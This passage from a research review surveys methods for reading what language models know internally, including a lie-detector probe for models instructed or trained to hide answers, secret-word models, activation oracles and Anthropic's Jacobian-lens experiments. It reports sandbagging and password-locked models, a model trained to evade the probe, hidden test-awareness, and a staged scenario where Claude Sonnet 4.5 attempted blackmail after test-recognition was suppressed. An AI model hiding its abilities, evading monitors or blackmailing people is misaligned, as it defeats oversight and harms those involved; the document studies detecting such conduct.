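Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. They read its choice at layer 62 with the lens, so the result measures what they could decode, not what the model reported. The choices carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept without the document and 1.05 bits with it, out of a possible 3.17. With the document, the average success rate was about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Much of this success came from "programming" and "truth", which the model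 also tended to choose after other injections.

The content of the document matters less than the first result suggests. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", balanced accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text, compared with about 70% for the original question with the explanatory document. A model might answer the vaguer question correctly just because the concept is prominent, even if it has no sign that someone put it there.

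In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document had the opposite effect. Balanced accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model answered "yes" on 97% of trials without an injection. These figures imply that it answered "yes" on only about 73% of trials with one. If the bell curves are equally wide, a looser criterion alone cannot lower accuracy below 50%, so the injection must have made "yes" less likely. This is another case of reversed evidence, like Qwen3-8B's judgments of who wrote the chat messages. In Qwen2.5-72B, the document raised accuracy from 55% to 88.6%, but other documents worked about as well.

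Post-training may teach models to deny having internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this idea, reporting that removing the directions behind refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. But it reports no detection in base models, so post-training seems to both produce the ability and discourage its use.

### Drift towards "yes" and mere anomaly

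An injection might push a model towards answering "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tested for this by asking questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, during the same injections. It found that a general drift towards "yes" could explain the apparent detections in Llama-3.1-8B. Other models mostly pass this check. Lindsey found no drift in Claude Opus 4.1. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, answers to simple factual questions moved by less than 0.2 points, but answers to questions the model often got wrong anyway, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points.

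The drift may also be specific to questions about injected thoughts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) asked a steered Qwen model whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At one setting, the model said "yes" in 16.3% of its coherent answers. It said "yes" more often when asked about its own thoughts, so the drift accounts for only part of the effect there.

A model might also detect that something is odd without being able to identify it. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that models which detect injections can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a matching change to the prompt. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) injected concepts into six vision-language models while showing them a plain grey image. Qwen3-VL-8B claimed to detect 61% of the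 injections but named only about 3% of the concepts.

Gemma-3-27B did much better, naming the concept on 34.7% of trials without claiming to see it in the image. It gave 3 false alarms in 972 trials with no injection. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected the same vectors but asked for the first word that came to mind, Gemma produced the concept on 3.3% of trials, so the injection wasn't simply making the model say the word. Four of the other models showed no such difference, and the fifth could not follow the first-word prompt.

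Gemma's ability was also limited to certain concepts. In five attempts at each of 150 concepts, it named 70 at least once. If all the concepts had been equally easy, its average success rate of 32% would have produced about 128. An object in the image reduced correct reports from 34.7% to 2.7%. Doubling the injection strength made the model say it saw the planted concept in the picture on 51% of trials, up from 22.7%.

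### Studies with sham trials

In a sham trial, the researcher asks whether something has changed although nothing has. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) compared real and sham changes in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' reports had an AUC of 0.5007, no better than guessing. The method could have detected an ability if there had been one, because a model that Ferrara trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, with vectors that were not in its training data.

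A probe detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and made no errors at the last layer before the answer. This is weaker evidence of latent knowledge than it seems, because an added vector leaves a trace in later layers that a classifier can learn to recognise whether or not the model represents that its states were altered. A more interesting sign came from Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial but stated lower confidence when its states had been altered (AUC 0.647).

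Some of Ferrara's changes affected single attention heads, and a model may have no words for such changes. In November, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) therefore used a vector that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness and fear. With this vector added, Qwen2.5-32B chose 80% to 83% of the time to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp, compared with 16% to 29% for a sadness vector. Yet it named pain in none of 2,880 trials, although a probe could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Even when the vector stayed on during the question and answer, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials at a similar strength.

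The label "pain" may be wrong. When Ferrara had a model complete text ending in "I feel:" at the standard strength, 9 of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty" or "ashamed", and none of 160 completions at any strength or with any vector mentioned physical pain. But in all 17,640 of its reports, the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed. A wrong label can't explain why it never reported any change.

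*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) found a positive result in models of similar size. The researchers added a concept vector at one of ten marked tokens or at none, and the model had to give the token's label or answer "none". On average, the three models located the right token on 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for a random choice of token. A general drift towards "yes" can't explain this accuracy, because the model had to identify which of the ten tokens had changed. The size of the disturbance isn't enough to explain it either, because random vectors of the same size left accuracy below 10%.

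Zou and colleagues favoured success by tuning the layer and strength for accuracy and keeping the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. On clean trials, the models correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time on average, but Llama-3.1-8B did so only 13% of the time with one set of labels. Each set had only 30 clean trials. The models didn't have to name the concept, so they could have been locating an anomaly without recognising the concept. The study shows that small models can sometimes report where a change occurred, but Ferrara's results suggest that they rarely do so without such selection.

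Zou and colleagues also found that different attention heads controlled whether the model reported a change and where it located that change. When they reset 32 "gate" heads to their values from a clean trial, the model more often answered "none", even if the "router" heads in a later layer still carried the position. The location could be available inside the model even when the model answered that there was no change.

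### The Concealed Information Test

Forensic psychologists use the Concealed Information Test, which David Lykken described in 1959, to find out what a person is deliberately hiding. Suppose a burglar stole a watch and the police have kept this detail secret. The examiner mentions a ring, a watch, a camera and a laptop, and records a bodily response to each, such as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. A suspect who recognises the watch should respond to it more strongly than to the other items, whatever they say. An innocent person would respond most to the watch about one time in four, by chance. With five such questions, an innocent person would respond most to the true item every time in only about one in 1,000 tests. Because the test compares one person's responses to several items, someone who responds strongly to everything doesn't look guilty.

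Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted this in September as the Probe of Internal Recognition. The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the researcher saves its internal state x at the last token of each option. Using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the researcher calculates

w = average of (state at the correct option − mean state at the decoys)

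For a new question, the method scores each option j as x_j · w and takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model "recognises". Dingeto calls the method reference-free because it needs no separate honest model. The researcher still has to know the answers to a few questions, but as few as ten were enough. The direction that accounts for most of the variation among options worked nearly as well and can be calculated without labels.

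Dingeto first told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The probe identified the hidden answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On questions the models could not answer correctly, it scored 0.28 to 0.40. The probe also worked on versions of Gemma 2 9B given extra training to hide their abilities. It scored 0.85 on one that answers correctly only when the prompt contains a trigger, and 0.93 on one that other researchers had locked with a password.

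Unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge, gave a different result. One such method lowered the score on the targeted knowledge from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never known. When Dingeto targeted only cybersecurity knowledge, the score there fell to 0.34, but the scores for other subjects also fell, from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry.

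A low score doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge, because this unlearning method redirects the internal representations of the targeted material that the probe reads. Other researchers have used light retraining to recover much of what such methods appeared to remove. Dingeto therefore counts an ability as erased when prompts, passwords and triggers fail to bring it back, and does not claim that the weights no longer contain it.

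A high score is more informative, unless the developer has trained the model to evade the probe, which a developer with access to the probe can do. Dingeto trained one model this way, and its probe score fell to the level for questions whose answers it didn't know, although it could still answer correctly when triggered.

### Models that keep a word secret

In tests with secret-word models, neither the prompt nor the model's answer names what the researcher is looking for, whereas multiple choice gives the probe a short list that includes the answer. Researchers make a secret-word model by fine-tuning an ordinary model on conversations in which the assistant gives hints about a word, such as "moon", but never writes it. The resulting model behaves normally in other conversations. Because the secret is one specific word, researchers can score attempts to discover it without relying on judgement.

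The hints can still give the word away. A method that reads the model's states while the model writes about tides and night skies could infer "moon" from the text alone. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) avoided this by using only states from the request for a hint, before the model had written anything. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) also used states from replies to unrelated requests. Its probes identified the word almost perfectly in every setting. But the training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so the probes may have learned to recognise each model instead of its word.

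### Activation oracles

Both studies used secret words to test activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Karvonen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. An oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "What is the secret word?" At each placeholder, the software takes the oracle's own state r and adds the direction of a saved state h from the other model:

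new state = r + s × |r| × h / |h|

Here |r| and |h| are the lengths of the vectors, and s is the strength, usually 1. Scaling h to the length of r keeps the input within the range the oracle was trained on. The oracle's training set had about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and tasks of predicting the words around a saved state.

An oracle's answers are easy to read but can be wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes oracles that invent details or give answers too vague to check. An oracle can also reconstruct the text near the saved state and answer from that, in which case a person could learn as much by reading the text.

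Torrielli and colleagues tested whether an oracle's confidence shows which answers to trust. They gave each of four oracles 6,000 trials with 20 possible secret words. The AUCs in the table measure how well each kind of confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, choice of 20 words | AUC of stated confidence | AUC of forced-choice probability |
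|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The oracles' written confidence scores were useless, and Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Scoring five fixed labels from "very low" to "very high" by their probabilities recovered part of the signal. Forced choice worked best, finding the right word in a third to a half of the trials where the free answer was wrong, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. The free answers had often been generic words such as "secret" or "password". The oracles therefore failed to report information they had, which is the same problem they were meant to reveal in other models.

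Bauer and colleagues also found a threshold problem. When asked whether a model's reasoning showed it flattering the user, an oracle tended to answer "No" every time. Its accuracy was 0.50, but the AUC of its margin was 0.83. An auditor who doesn't know the possible answers can instead ask the same question repeatedly and keep only answers that recur. On the secret-word task, requiring 80% agreement among ten answers raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of the cases, losing roughly three fifths of the correct answers.

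Bersia and Gaintseva found in July that training an oracle on the model under suspicion can make the oracle worse. They compared an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B with oracles trained on secret-word versions of it. On models trained only to give hints, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on models with the same secret.

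Probes could still identify the word from the failing oracles' internal states, but the oracles' later layers ranked it poorly. Removing the extra weights from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore it. A plausible explanation is that the oracles learned to ignore the secret because it was present in every training example and so never helped them tell examples apart. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, and the experiment covered only five words and one base model. Still, an auditor has good reason to use an oracle trained on the original model, if one is available.

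### From planted content to ordinary knowledge

Results on injected vectors generalize least well to knowledge that a model acquires in ordinary training. That training doesn't teach the model to report vectors added from outside, so a failure to report them doesn't show that it would also fail to report states it reaches by itself. Successful detection is just as hard to generalize from, because an injected vector may be easier to detect than ordinary knowledge.

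A secret word is closer to learned knowledge, but narrow training on one word may leave an unusually clear trace, and the secret is the same in every conversation. Dingeto's test comes closest to the ordinary case because the models learned the answers in normal training and the researcher added only the reason to hide them. But the test applies only when someone can list the possible answers.

Safety researchers often want to detect things that change from one prompt to the next, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a "§" in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier internal states, using tools built on the original model. Across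 four sets of prompts, the median AUC was 0.66 for the best linear probe, 0.72 for the best Jacobian lens reading and 0.63 for the best oracle reading. On one set, all three were close to chance.

These scores are much lower than those for secret words, but the tools may not be the only cause. The symbol is an imperfect sign of what the model recognised. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a general-knowledge exam but in only 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in one safety test, where the original model had mentioned being tested somewhat more often. The model may also have recognised some tests only after the point where the tools read its states.

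Models that nobody trained to hide their awareness show a similar gap. Donnelly and colleagues describe the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 volunteered that it was being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The question may have prompted the model to look for signs of a test, so the 45.5% doesn't show how many tests it had recognised while working.

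## Interventions that show which representations can reach a report

Researchers can find out which internal states a model's report comes from by changing one part of a state and checking whether the report changes too. A better question can make a model report something it had left out, but the answer doesn't show which states the report came from. A probe can't show this either, because it may read information that the model never uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a long series of intervention experiments at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

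### The Jacobian lens

Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an internal state affects the words a model produces at that position and later. A tiny change to one number in a middle-layer vector passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries some of it to later positions, so the final vectors at that position and later ones shift slightly. A Jacobian is the table of all these effects. Each entry is the shift in one number of a final vector divided by the change to one number of the earlier vector.

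A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever part the word plays in that text. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, and within each passage over every position t and every position t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the state at layer ℓ and position t. To read a state h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last steps:

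lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm function rescales the vector, and W_U converts it into a score for every token. Ranking these scores gives a list of the words that the state tends to make the model say. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, the direction in the state that corresponds to one token.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains why an averaged direction can be useful for a particular text. The average effect of a small step equals the effect calculated from the average Jacobian, so among all steps of the same tiny length, one along the J-lens vector for "spider" raises the score of "spider" the most on average. This holds only for tiny steps, but the experiments take large ones.

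The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the state unchanged, as if the middle layers already used the final layer's format. The tuned lens learns its correction by predicting the model's output, so it tends to show the answer too early. On one question, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments of words below them. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards.

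Counting later words also helps the lens. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before it is clear whether the text will need them. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later. Nanda notes that versions of the lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

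The researchers can also use J-lens vectors to edit a state. To remove a concept, they subtract the part of the state that lies along its vector. If h is the state and d is the vector scaled to length 1, the new state is h − (h · d)d. To swap two concepts, they work out how much of each vector the state contains and exchange the two amounts. A state with 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby" would then have 0.5 of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby". The part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

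### What J-space is

J-space is the set of states that are sums of a small number of J-lens vectors with positive weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25 vectors. Each choice of 25 vectors gives a cone, and J-space is the union of these cones.

The limit on how many J-lens vectors a state can combine makes J-space different from a linear subspace, such as a flat plane through the origin of three-dimensional space. If two points lie in a subspace, so does their sum. But if two states in J-space each use a different set of 25 vectors, their sum will usually need 50 and so fall outside J-space. Without the limit, J-lens vectors could typically combine to produce any state, because a model's vocabulary has more tokens than its state has numbers.

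The J-space part of a state is the closest point in J-space, which a search procedure finds approximately, and the remainder is the rest of the state. "Outside J-space" therefore means only that a few J-lens vectors can't describe something well, and the model may still be able to say it. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the states. The lens gave mostly meaningless words in the first third of the model and mainly the next word in the last few layers, so the experiments focus on the layers between.

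### Which part of a concept changes the answer

In the simplest experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If "soccer" ranked first in the lens output just before the answer, swapping it for "rugby" made the model say "rugby". The experiment covered 14 categories and used only targets that were not already among the model's ten most likely answers.

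They then tested whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. They made a vector for each concept from prompts such as "Tell me about soccer", as Lindsey did for concept injection. They split each vector into a J-space part, which held a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They scaled both parts to the same length and swapped each separately.

A second experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to infer that the animal is a spider. Replacing the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers split a probe for the intermediate concept in the same way.

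| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target reaches the top five answers | Two-step question: answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The contrast between 59% and 5% results partly from the method. Gurnee and colleagues chose J-lens vectors for their effect on the words a model says, so a push along them should change the answer more than an equal push in other directions. The test also compares the two parts at equal strength, although in the original vector a part with 6% to 7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder.

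The two-step questions are better evidence because when researchers swapped in "ant", the model said "6", the number of legs an ant has. The vector for "ant" might contain some of the vector for "6", which could also explain this result. But swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model worked out the answer from the concept.

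The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder affects the answer only by bringing the new concept back into J-space. But holding the J-space values fixed also restores the original concept at every layer, which pulls the answer back towards the original. The fall from 28% to 6% therefore doesn't rule out that the remainder also affects the answer in other ways.

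Another intervention tested how a concept travels from one position to another. The researchers injected J-lens vectors while the model read the user's message and asked it to name any injected thought. They then disabled the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that carried J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. Disabling the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for the random heads. These reports therefore depended on a small set of heads that have little effect on ordinary text prediction.

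### Using information without naming it

Two experiments separate reporting a property from using it. In the first, the model read one of eight passages, each in a language the text never named. It had to name the language, answer questions that depended on knowing it, continue the text, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. The researchers swapped the name of the language for another while the model processed the question.

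When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when the researchers inserted a French sentence. Results for the other passages were similar.

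"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, including those the swap didn't affect. Like a probe, the lens can therefore show a word that has no effect on the task.

J-space may still play a part in continuing a text. The researchers edited only the question, so the model could still draw on unedited states from the passage. One swapped concept may also be too weak to outweigh a whole passage of Spanish words. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) report that removing one direction seemed to have no effect, but removing ten had an effect.

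The second experiment avoids the first of these problems because the researchers made the swap at every position. Models that continue text with fixed line lengths keep track of how many characters a line contains to decide where to break it. The model did three tasks on each of eleven passages. When it only had to continue the text, it broke the lines at about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers appeared. They appeared at even more positions when it had to give the first letter of that number, even though it never wrote the number itself.

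In one passage, the model gave a line's length as 46 characters. After the researchers replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties, it said 65, and its answer for the count's first letter changed from "F" to "S". The line break did not move, but this adds little, because a swap can't do much when the lens contains no numbers to exchange. The stronger evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly while the lens showed no count. The lens did show the count when the model was asked for it, so the missing count during line breaking is unlikely to mean that the lens can't detect numbers at all.

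With samples this small, the contrasts are more reliable than the individual rates. If all eight reports of a language changed and none of the eight continuations did, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. But the true rate could be as high as about 31% with no changes in eight continuations, and about 24% with no changes in eleven.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, across a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification barely fell. They left the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens in place so that the intervention would not just stop the model from saying its answer. This exclusion is sensible, but it also protects ordinary text prediction, so it partly explains why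 the model remained fluent.

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes what the model lost as its "higher-order cognitive functions". The model also did much worse at translation and trivia questions, so the boundary is less clear than that description suggests. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need J-space.

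### What a question can change

The line-length experiment shows that a model may use a property constantly without having its name ready to report, and that asking about the property can bring the name into J-space. A test of latent knowledge that relies on unprompted descriptions, or on lens readings taken during another task, can therefore miss information that a direct question would elicit.

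Gurnee and colleagues tested this with pairs of questions about the same passage. One asked for the next word, and the other asked about a feature such as that word's part of speech. When asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared near the top of the lens's ranking. When the question was about part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. They found similar differences for verb tense, British spelling and tone.

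These questions came before the passage, so they could change how the model processed it. A correct answer shows that the model can name the property when asked, but not that the name was available before the question. Even a question placed after the passage could prompt the model to work out a name it hadn't formed earlier.

A question can also introduce a word that doesn't fit the text. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens. They also used a probe for whether code was in Python, with the J-space part removed. This probe responded to real Python code but hardly at all to the instruction. The instruction had made the word "Python" available without causing the model to re-encode the code as Python.

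Mentioning a concept in the prompt may be enough to make it appear in the lens. When the prompt mentioned a concept while the model copied an unrelated sentence, the concept reached the top of the lens on most trials, almost as often as when the model was told to concentrate on it. If a researcher asks whether a scenario is fake and then finds "fake" in the lens, the word may have come from the question. A fair test would be to ask the same question about genuine scenarios and compare the readings.

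### Naming a concept and avoiding it

People can show that information is available to them by naming it or by using it to avoid an answer. Psychologists test the second ability with a method that Larry Jacoby published in 1991. In a common version, people briefly see a word such as "table" and then complete "tab___". In the inclusion condition, they should use the word they saw if they can. In the exclusion condition, they should use any other word.

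People who are aware of the word can follow both instructions. An automatic influence, by contrast, makes "table" more likely whichever instruction they get. Let C be the probability that a person can control the response and A the probability that the word comes to mind automatically when they can't. Then

inclusion rate = C + (1 − C)A

exclusion failure rate = (1 − C)A

Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives C, the estimate of control. If people write "table" 60% of the time under inclusion and 25% under exclusion, C is 0.35 and A, the estimate of automatic influence, is 0.25 / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.38. The calculation assumes that control and automatic influence are independent, and that people have equal control in both conditions. Some people would write "table" without having seen it, so experimenters need to measure that rate separately.

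The method is attractive because participants don't have to say whether they saw the word, but it doesn't remove the criterion entirely. A person who half saw "table" but wasn't sure enough to reject it would also fail to exclude it. In 2008, Persaud and Cowey used an exclusion task to argue that blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache recount proposing such a test to the Anthropic team. In the resulting experiment, each sentence implied a concept without naming it. One described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues kept 63 items on which the model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 85% when told to name it and at most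 15% when told to avoid it.

Removing the implied concept's J-lens vector from later layers (75% to 92% of the way through the model) made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. Removing it from earlier layers (38% to 54%) left naming almost unchanged but raised the probability of saying the forbidden word about fivefold. Removing the vector of another concept from the same category, with an equal-sized change to the state, had a much smaller effect.

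The researchers didn't calculate Jacoby's C, but a hypothetical case shows how the result would affect it. If naming stayed at 95% while failures to avoid rose from 5% to 25%, C would fall from 0.90 to 0.70, but a test of naming alone would show no difference.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses the early representation to suppress the word. A simpler explanation is that avoidance takes an extra step, because the model has to identify France before it can choose something else. Without the early vector, the model may work out "France" again from other information in time to name it, but too late to choose another country. Asking for the capital of the implied country would help separate the explanations, because this also takes an extra step but requires no suppression. If removing the early vector damaged those answers as much as it damaged avoidance, suppression would not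 be needed to explain the result.

Under either explanation, the model could still name a concept after that concept's J-lens vector was removed from the early layers, so the vector at those layers is not the only source of a later report.

### What the lens can miss

The lens has one vector per token, so it handles concepts with multi-token names badly. "Blackmail", for example, appeared only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens, which builds a vector for a whole word from the model's average state just before it would say that word. Using this method to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which swapping the names' first tokens could not do. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the answer too early.

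Swaps work better for some concepts than others, even among those with single-token names. In one test, the researchers swapped a country, month, animal or number for another and asked the model for facts about it. The answer followed the swap in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. A failed swap may therefore mean that the J-lens vector poorly matches the model's representation of the concept, not that the model doesn't need that representation.

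Averaging over contexts causes a similar problem, because a direction's effects on the output can cancel out if they differ between texts. Wang and Reid examined a lens that spanned 39 layers of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The lens's top word matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time, but the lens could still recover "Italy" from a riddle about a country shaped like a boot. A lens can pick out some concepts well while losing most of the rest of the state.

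A more basic limit is that the researchers defined J-space by its effect on words, so they can't use it to show that everything a model has available for reasoning takes a verbal form. A plan or an image with no short name might guide the model's behaviour without appearing in the lens.

### Replications outside Anthropic

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, using a lens averaged over 25 prompts. Swapping concepts changed the model's verbal reports in the expected direction, but only weakly. Instructing the model to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well, and the tests with several languages succeeded. The tests of planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks these failures may be due to experimental error or a weaker model.

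The most important qualification is their result on two-step questions, where swapping the intermediate concept changed the answers but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs so closely related, such as France and Paris, that changing one also changed the other. The swaps therefore don't show that this model took a separate intermediate step. Nanda's list of experiments also omits the language, line-length and exclusion tests, which matter most for distinguishing using information from reporting it.

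Nanda's review accepts that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, and that the lens gives useful access to it, but questions a prominent experiment on blackmail. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13. They conclude that recognising the test had helped restrain the model. The removal also cut the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested from 71% to 3%. Nanda points out that the removal may simply have stopped the model from writing those words, which would have changed its later reasoning. Having the model choose an action without writing anything first would reduce this problem.

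Other researchers can now run such tests with *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which provides ready-made lenses for eight models. Results will probably vary with the model, and *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller model.

Wang and Reid ran the broadest outside test, using eleven kinds of intervention on Qwen3.6-27B and two models that pass their states through the same layers repeatedly. One of these, Huginn, could put content it had computed itself into words 98% of the time, but reported none of the 97 concepts that the researchers injected. The other, Ouro, could report injected concepts. Wang and Reid think this is because its developers trained it to produce readable output after every pass, but the two models also differ in other ways. A researcher who tested Huginn only with injected concepts would have wrongly concluded that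 it couldn't report its internal states.

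## Where the comparison with human perception fails

Experiments on people rely on three usually unstated facts: a glimpse fades within a second, a surprise works only once, and the person who saw the display is also the one who answers. None of these holds for a language model. How much this matters depends partly on whether models and brains handle reportable information in similar ways, as Dehaene and Naccache believe.

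### The case for a deep parallel

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness. The theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes, such as recognising faces or parsing sentences, that mostly run separately and without awareness. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace and becomes available to all these processes, including the ones that produce speech. On this theory, being conscious of something just means that information about it has entered the workspace.

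Dehaene and Naccache see J-space as a close counterpart to the human workspace. It contains a small part of what the model represents, the model can report it, and many kinds of computation can use it, while routine tasks such as breaking lines continue without it. J-space contents also have an unusually wide influence. Gurnee and colleagues found that feed-forward networks in the middle layers respond up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions of equal length. Because nobody designed the model to work this way, Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible thinking.

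One proposed test comes from research on conditioning. People can learn, without awareness, that one event predicts another if the two overlap, but they need awareness if a gap of a second or two separates them. In Anthropic's version, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that started with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space contents impaired prediction of the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. This fits the theory, although the longer sequences may be easier to disrupt simply because they are harder.

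Dehaene and Naccache also concede large differences. Loops between brain regions keep the human workspace active, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once, although reading back its own output partly makes up for this. The model has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory because it doesn't change the model's weights. They therefore think the model probably lacks any sense of being a continuing self.

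### Time

The longer the delay before the tone, the less of the image Sperling's observers had left. A transformer's cached keys and values, by contrast, stay the same however much text follows. Dehaene and Naccache describe all past tokens as "equally and jointly available" to the model's attention, but the stored information isn't equally easy to use. In the KEY1 experiment, more filler text made the right word harder to recover, even with a probe.

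Models can become much worse at identifying their own words after a delay. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on word pairs. The model copied the second word of some pairs from the user and made up the second word of others. When asked about the source during the same trial, the models identified their own words every time. When asked after a whole block of pairs, without feedback, they identified 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's. Part of this drop comes from a bias towards crediting the user. But if "I made it up" counts as "yes", the averages across models imply a d′ of only about 0.4, so the models could barely tell the two sources apart. The delay also added many similar pairs, so the result looks more like interference between memories than like a fading image.

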